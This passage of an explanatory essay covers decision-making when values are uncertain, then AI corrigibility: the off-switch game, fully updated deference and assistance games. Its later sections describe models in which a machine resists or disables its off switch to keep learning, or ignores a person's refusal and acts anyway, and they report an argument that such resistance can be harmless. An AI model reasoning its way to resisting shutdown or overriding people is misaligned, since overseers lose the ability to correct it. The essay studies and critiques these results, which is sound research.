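An agent may know all its options in detail and still not know how to balance its values. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), denies that such an agent must have a single ranking. Someone committed to repaying a debt ranks both paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying, but the commitment leaves open how cash and cheque compare, which is different from making them equally good.

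Levi holds that a rational act need only be admissible, not optimal. As London and Mohseni describe his method, an act is admissible, roughly, if it is best on at least one weighted average of the values the agent is torn between. If several acts are admissible, the agent uses secondary values to choose among them. Suppose someone is torn between honesty and kindness. Telling the truth scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, lying scores 0 for honesty and 10 for kindness, and a tactful silence scores 6 on both. These are the shopper's numbers for carrots, apples and the mixed bag, but here there are no probabilities to use as weights, so all three acts are admissible. If silence scored only 4 on both, it would not be admissible, because at any weights either the truth or the lie scores at least 5.

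In this model, inquiry can settle the weights while the values stay fixed. London and Mohseni show that refining the acts can sometimes make weights unnecessary. Suppose telling the truth scores 10 for honesty and 2 for kindness, while lying scores 0 and 8. The agent then notices that it could tell the truth bluntly, which scores 10 and −5, or gently, which scores 10 and 9. If the two ways were equally likely, the old scores were the averages of the new ones, so the reflection principle holds for each value separately. The gentle truth beats the lie on both values, so the agent can choose it without putting honesty and kindness on a common scale. This is an advantage over every method of normalisation. It also helps someone who thinks weighing the values would be wrong, as a follower of Kant may think about putting a price on a person.

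The theorem for such cases is weak, though. It states that if the agent already gives positive probability to a suitable range of results that would resolve the dilemma, reflection will resolve it with positive probability. That probability may be tiny, and an agent who still faces the dilemma after reflection needs either weights or a rule like Levi's.

### Becoming aware of something new

Most work on growing awareness deals with how probabilities should change when an agent discovers a new possibility. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) construct states from acts and consequences, so each state specifies the consequence of every act. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence, as Europeans did when they encountered syphilis, makes nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four states in two.

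In both cases, the old states, or the events they have become, keep their relative probabilities. If two states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new one gets 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32. Conditionalisation does the opposite, removing states and scaling up the rest. The theory does not determine how probable the new state should be. It does require the agent to rank lotteries over familiar consequences as before, so the utilities of those consequences stay fixed. An agent that becomes aware of something new may change its mind about which act to choose, but not about how good half an orange is, which is the kind of change London and Mohseni wanted to allow.

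London and Mohseni identify Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* as the nearest predecessor to their work. Bradley also models growing awareness by splitting propositions and adding new ones, but he keeps the old probability ratios. London and Mohseni add uncertainty about utilities and allow the ratios to change, since reflection may make dividing the orange seem more or less probable than before.

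There are independent reasons to relax the requirement that new awareness preserve the ratios between an agent's existing probabilities. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a mathematician who first hears of the Riemann hypothesis and changes their beliefs about what is true, without learning that any event has occurred. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) notes that, by the time we can observe an agent's new beliefs, the agent may also have learned some ordinary facts, so any change in the ratios may not be due to the new awareness.

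In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson defend a weaker rule for agents that expect to become more aware. Suppose you are planning a day at the beach. You give sunshine and cloud a probability of 0.4 each, and leave 0.2 for weather you haven't thought of. You expect that once you have thought of it, your probabilities for sunshine and cloud will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal chance. On average, each stays at 0.4, so you satisfy the weaker rule, but you are certain that the ratio between them will change. If you broke the weaker rule as well, a bookmaker who knew your probabilities could sell you bets that together guaranteed you a loss.

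This leaves open how to value something you cannot yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a consequence called "none of the above" and give it both a probability and a utility, which is high if the unknown excites the agent and low if it frightens them. Suppose a sailor gives safe arrival in India a utility of 1 and drowning 0. The familiar route arrives safely with probability 0.7. An untried route has a 0.5 chance of safe arrival and a 0.2 chance of leading to something unforeseen, with utility u. The untried route is better only if 0.5 + 0.2u > 0.7, which means u > 1, so the sailor must expect the unforeseen to be better than reaching India. Karni and Vierø can infer u from the agent's choices in their model, but a sailor who is still deciding needs a way to choose a value for u. They leave the anticipation of new acts, as opposed to new consequences,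 for later work.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest how to arrive at such a number. They are replying to the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that nobody can choose rationally whether to become a parent, because only having a child reveals what it is like. Steele and Stefánsson advise asking how someone exactly like you, but more aware, would judge the outcome. If you don't know, you should average over the value functions v⁺ that you might come to have:

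v(x) = Σ P(v⁺) · v⁺(x).

This is the reflection principle again, applied to outcomes instead of acts. It is also the mixture utility, with your possible later selves as the candidates. The formula assumes that you will become more aware without changing in any other way, that your probabilities for events will stay the same, and that you don't mind which values you end up with. London and Mohseni similarly set aside experiences that transform an agent's preferences and consider only more precise versions of commitments it already has.

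The later value functions must also share a zero and a unit with the present one, an assumption Steele and Stefánsson state explicitly. The arborist needed the same assumption to average the 7 assigned by someone who cares about seeds with the 3 assigned by someone who wants the orange whole. A prospective parent may fully trust their more aware self but be unable to compare that self's joy in a sociable child with their own present enjoyment of a quiet weekend. Until they can, the formula does not give them a value for having the child.

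## Artificial agents that are unsure of their goal

Designers might give a machine the goal of satisfying a person's preferences without being able to write down what those preferences are. The machine's utility function is then the same as the person's, and the machine can learn about it from somebody who knows more. This could make its position easier than that of a shopper who is unsure of their own tastes and can learn about them only by tasting or thinking. Some researchers hope that such a machine would let people correct it or switch it off, because it would treat their intervention as evidence about its own goal.

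### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this hope into a small model. A robot is considering an act that has utility u for a person. The person knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the act and wait. The person then either permits the act, which yields u, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

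A rational person permits the act only if u is positive, so waiting yields max(u, 0). A robot that doesn't wait can get only the higher of E[u] and 0. Deferring is therefore worth

Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

This is the value of information for a perfect test of whether u is positive, so by Good's theorem it is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

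Suppose u is equally likely to be 10 or −6. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. Deferring has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so Δ is 3. If the bad value were −14, acting at once would be worth −2, and a robot that couldn't ask would switch itself off. Deferring would still be worth 5, but its advantage would now come from the chance that the person tells the robot to go ahead.

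The argument works only if the robot is unsure of u. A robot that is certain u is 10 gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if there is any chance the person will press the switch by mistake. The person's decision must also depend on u. If lightning disabled a waiting robot half the time regardless of u, waiting would be worth only ½ × 2 = 1, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the robot should act at once.

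*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model using another of Harsanyi's devices, in which Nature first draws u from a distribution that both players know. The robot's doubt about its utility function then becomes doubt about Nature's move, much as U* turned the shopper's doubt about taste into doubt about which pair they would get.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. This person permits the act with probability

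π(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. In the example with 10 and −6, a person with β = 4 permits the good act 92 per cent of the time and the bad one 18 per cent of the time. Deferring to them is worth about 4.1, still much more than 2. At β = 20 the figures are 62 and 43 per cent, deferring is worth about 1.8, and the robot should act without asking. That can be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

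If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision responds to u.

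A robot with no idea what people want can't tell which act to propose, so designers shouldn't make it as unsure as possible, even though this formula may seem to imply that they should. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a noisy observation of u, it produced the most value if its uncertainty matched what the observation justified. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but reduced the value, more steeply when the robot had more acts to choose from.

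### After the machine has learned

As Cohen argued, an agent that can learn nothing more about its utility function acts on the mixture utility. Deferring then has no value as information, which is the basis of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a challenge from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

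For example, a machine might shop for someone who knows whether they like carrots or apples but is bad at picking fresh ones.

| The machine's plan | Person likes carrots | Person likes apples | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the mixed bag now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Let the person do the shopping | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Watch the person eat, then do the shopping | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the first two plans were the only ones, the machine would hand over the shopping. But it does better by watching and then shopping itself. Once it has watched, it would lose 2 units of utility by handing over, so it has no reason to defer. It also has a reason to resist being switched off before it has watched the person eat. It compares 8 with 10 and will give up as much as 2 units of utility to stay on, because watching will give it useful information, even though it can't yet predict what that information will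 be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this. They acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn only from the person's decision, which they call a limitation, and note that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. If a robot could find out u for itself, its expected utility would be 5, compared with 4.1 if it deferred to the person with β = 4.

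The machine has a reason to defer to a person only because the person's choices depend on the correct utility function, which also means it can learn about that function by watching those choices. A machine that believed it couldn't learn from watching people would therefore have little reason to let them choose.

In this example, the machine's resistance doesn't harm the person, since they get 10 instead of 8. It does harm when the person's actual preferences are not among those the machine considers possible. Suppose the person likes only pears, but the machine gives this zero probability. However long it watches them, it will keep choosing between carrots and apples and still expect to shop better than they would. Their attempts to stop it cannot raise the probability of pears above zero. Astral Codex Ten describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in our favourite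 colour and is unsure only about the colour.

### Aligned but not correctable

In a comment on Cohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah did not find fully updated deference a very compelling objection. Shah considers two other problems harder. The first is constructing a distribution over utility functions that is sure to include the true one, perhaps with a non-trivial probability. The second is interpreting observations correctly. To learn from what people do, the machine needs the probability of each observation under each candidate utility function, and Shah argues that these probabilities are arbitrary, not facts about the world.

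The second problem arises even with only two candidates. Suppose the person takes an apple. A machine that assumes people pick the food they prefer in four out of five choices will raise its probability that this person prefers apples from 0.5 to 0.8. A machine that assumes the person is dieting, and picks the food they like less in four out of five choices, will lower it to 0.2. If the person keeps taking apples, each machine will become more confident in its own answer. An apple lover who indulges and a carrot lover who diets make the same choices, so those choices alone can't show which machine is right.

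If both problems somehow went away, Shah thinks it would be fine for the machine to maximise expected utility, even though the machine would then prevent people from switching it off. It would be "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means open to correction. The shopping machine with the right candidates is an example.

Shah is right that resistance from such a machine would be harmless. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong, and in those cases a fully updated machine has no reason to obey it. Making a machine unsure of its utility function therefore can't replace giving it a good prior and a good account of human behaviour.

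Cohen agreed about the second problem but was not convinced that it was prohibitively hard. He added that the machine must already have a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops gaining much information. He suggested that this might amount to being able to identify the best policy. Shah thought this was too strict, because a household robot does not need to find the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

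### How soon learning runs out

Cohen's post also claims that the information an agent expects to gain along its own path goes to zero "pretty fast", and cites a theorem. Shah pointed out that the theorem gives only the limit, not how fast the gain approaches it. Cohen conceded this, but believed that the expected gains at all future steps add up to a finite total, so the gain at step t would shrink faster than 1/t.

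The total expected gain is finite if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. Each expected gain equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and entropy cannot go below zero, so the expected gains cannot add up to more than the initial entropy, which is 1 bit for the shopper. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this argument for an agent that is unsure which environment it is in. This bound applies to the agent's own expectations, so the paper divides it by the prior probability of the truth to get a bound for the true environment. For the shopper, this gives 2 bits. If the prior excludes the truth, there is no such bound.

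But the finite total does not imply Cohen's rate. Suppose a shopper takes weaker and weaker tests on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the k-th test has an expected gain of 0.1/k² bits. The gains add up to only about 0.16 bits, but from the tenth test (day 1,024) onwards, each test's gain is larger than 1/t, where t is the day number. The rate would follow if the gains never increased from one step to the next, but an agent may learn nothing for a hundred days and then ask a useful question. Information gain tends to zero, but we can't say when it will become negligible.

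An agent can also stop learning before it has learned the truth. Houlding's diner would learn nothing by eating apples every day, and would never find out about bananas. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out more generally that even a Bayesian agent with an extremely broad prior learns how good its own policy is, but usually not what its other options would have led to. A machine could therefore lose its reason to consult people while it is still badly wrong about what they want.

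Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that avoids this by exploring with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. They proved that its performance approaches the best possible, provided that it doesn't become ever more farsighted and that the true environment is among its hypotheses. They admit that this doesn't guarantee usefulness, since an agent that destroys itself at the first step, and can get no reward afterwards, also meets the standard. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the fading of information gain as an advantage, because a bonus for it encourages early exploration and then disappears. This is convenient for training, but a drawback if information gain was the machine's reason to defer.

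### Deferring and learning

A machine may refuse to defer even while it still has much to learn. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons, and one is that the machine may not value learning. This can happen if it follows a risk-averse rule, has vague probabilities, or doubts that it will update by conditionalisation. Neth had already shown that any doubt of this last kind can make free information harmful. He thinks advanced machines would have this doubt because exact conditionalisation is too demanding to compute in general and any physical mechanism for updating can go wrong.

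Secondly, the person's answer may be misleading. In Neth's example, which adapts one by Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preference. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking and obeying is worth

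0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself.

Rob satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem and would never turn down a chance to hear Alice's answer. But having to obey it can lower his expected utility, because a robot that defers gives up the option to hear "no" and book anyway. At ε = 2 per cent, booking the hotel still has an expected utility of about 2.8 after Alice says no. If Rob is free to ignore her, he will therefore book regardless of her answer, with an expected utility of 40. Having to obey reduces this to 39.7.

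The same calculation for an act worth either 10 or −6 shows how much error a robot will tolerate before it stops deferring.

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to a reliable person | Highest error rate at which deferring is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 9 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |

As the robot grows more confident, it gains less by deferring, and deferring is worthwhile only if the person makes fewer mistakes. The robot may therefore stop deferring long before it has finished learning. A small penalty for asking has a similar effect. If waiting for an answer reduced utility by 0.1, the robot in the last row would not ask even a perfectly reliable person.

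Neth's two reasons apply to different versions of the game. If the person's decision takes effect automatically, the robot does not have to interpret it, so only misleading answers give it a reason not to defer. If the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself, misleading answers give it no reason to avoid listening, though it may ignore what it hears. Doubt about its own updating may still give it a reason not to listen at all.

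One may reply that a robot shouldn't obey an answer that is probably mistaken, and Neth accepts that Rob is reasonable if his prior is. But the point of making machines unsure was to avoid specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth sees a dilemma for anybody who wants to prove that machines will defer. Strong assumptions give strong theorems that may not apply to real machines, while weaker assumptions apply more widely but prove little.

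### Recent work on assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the idea on a larger scale, with a machine that helps somebody build a structure in Minecraft without being told what they want to build. Its algorithm, which extends the game-playing program AlphaZero and separates prediction from action, produced much more effective assistants than a standard training method. The paper also argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the machine's success depends on the person's true utility rather than their approval. This argument holds only if the machine interprets people correctly, and the paper treats modelling human behaviour as one of the two main challenges.

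People's actions are harder to interpret when they act strategically. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's best policy depends on what the machine currently believes, and what the machine should infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy. Someone who expects the machine to guess apples may act differently from someone who expects it to guess carrots, even if both want carrots. This makes Shah's second problem worse than in the dieting example, because the machine also has to know what the person thinks it believes.

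*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the person as a sender of signals whose type consists of a utility function and random errors, so the machine has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. In the basic version, both players know the distributions from which the utility function and the errors are drawn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* likewise assumes that both players know the machine's prior. These assumptions let researchers calculate good strategies, but they require the prior that Shah and Neth consider hard to specify.

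*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops the assumption that the person's preference stays fixed. In each round, the person has a preference from a given list and acts, and the machine sees the action but not the preference. This affects the argument about information gain, which was based on the machine gradually discovering a single truth. If the person may want something different tomorrow and the machine can't predict what, it will still have something to learn from them, however much it has learned today. That preserves its reason to pay attention to them, though not necessarily a reason to let them switch it off.
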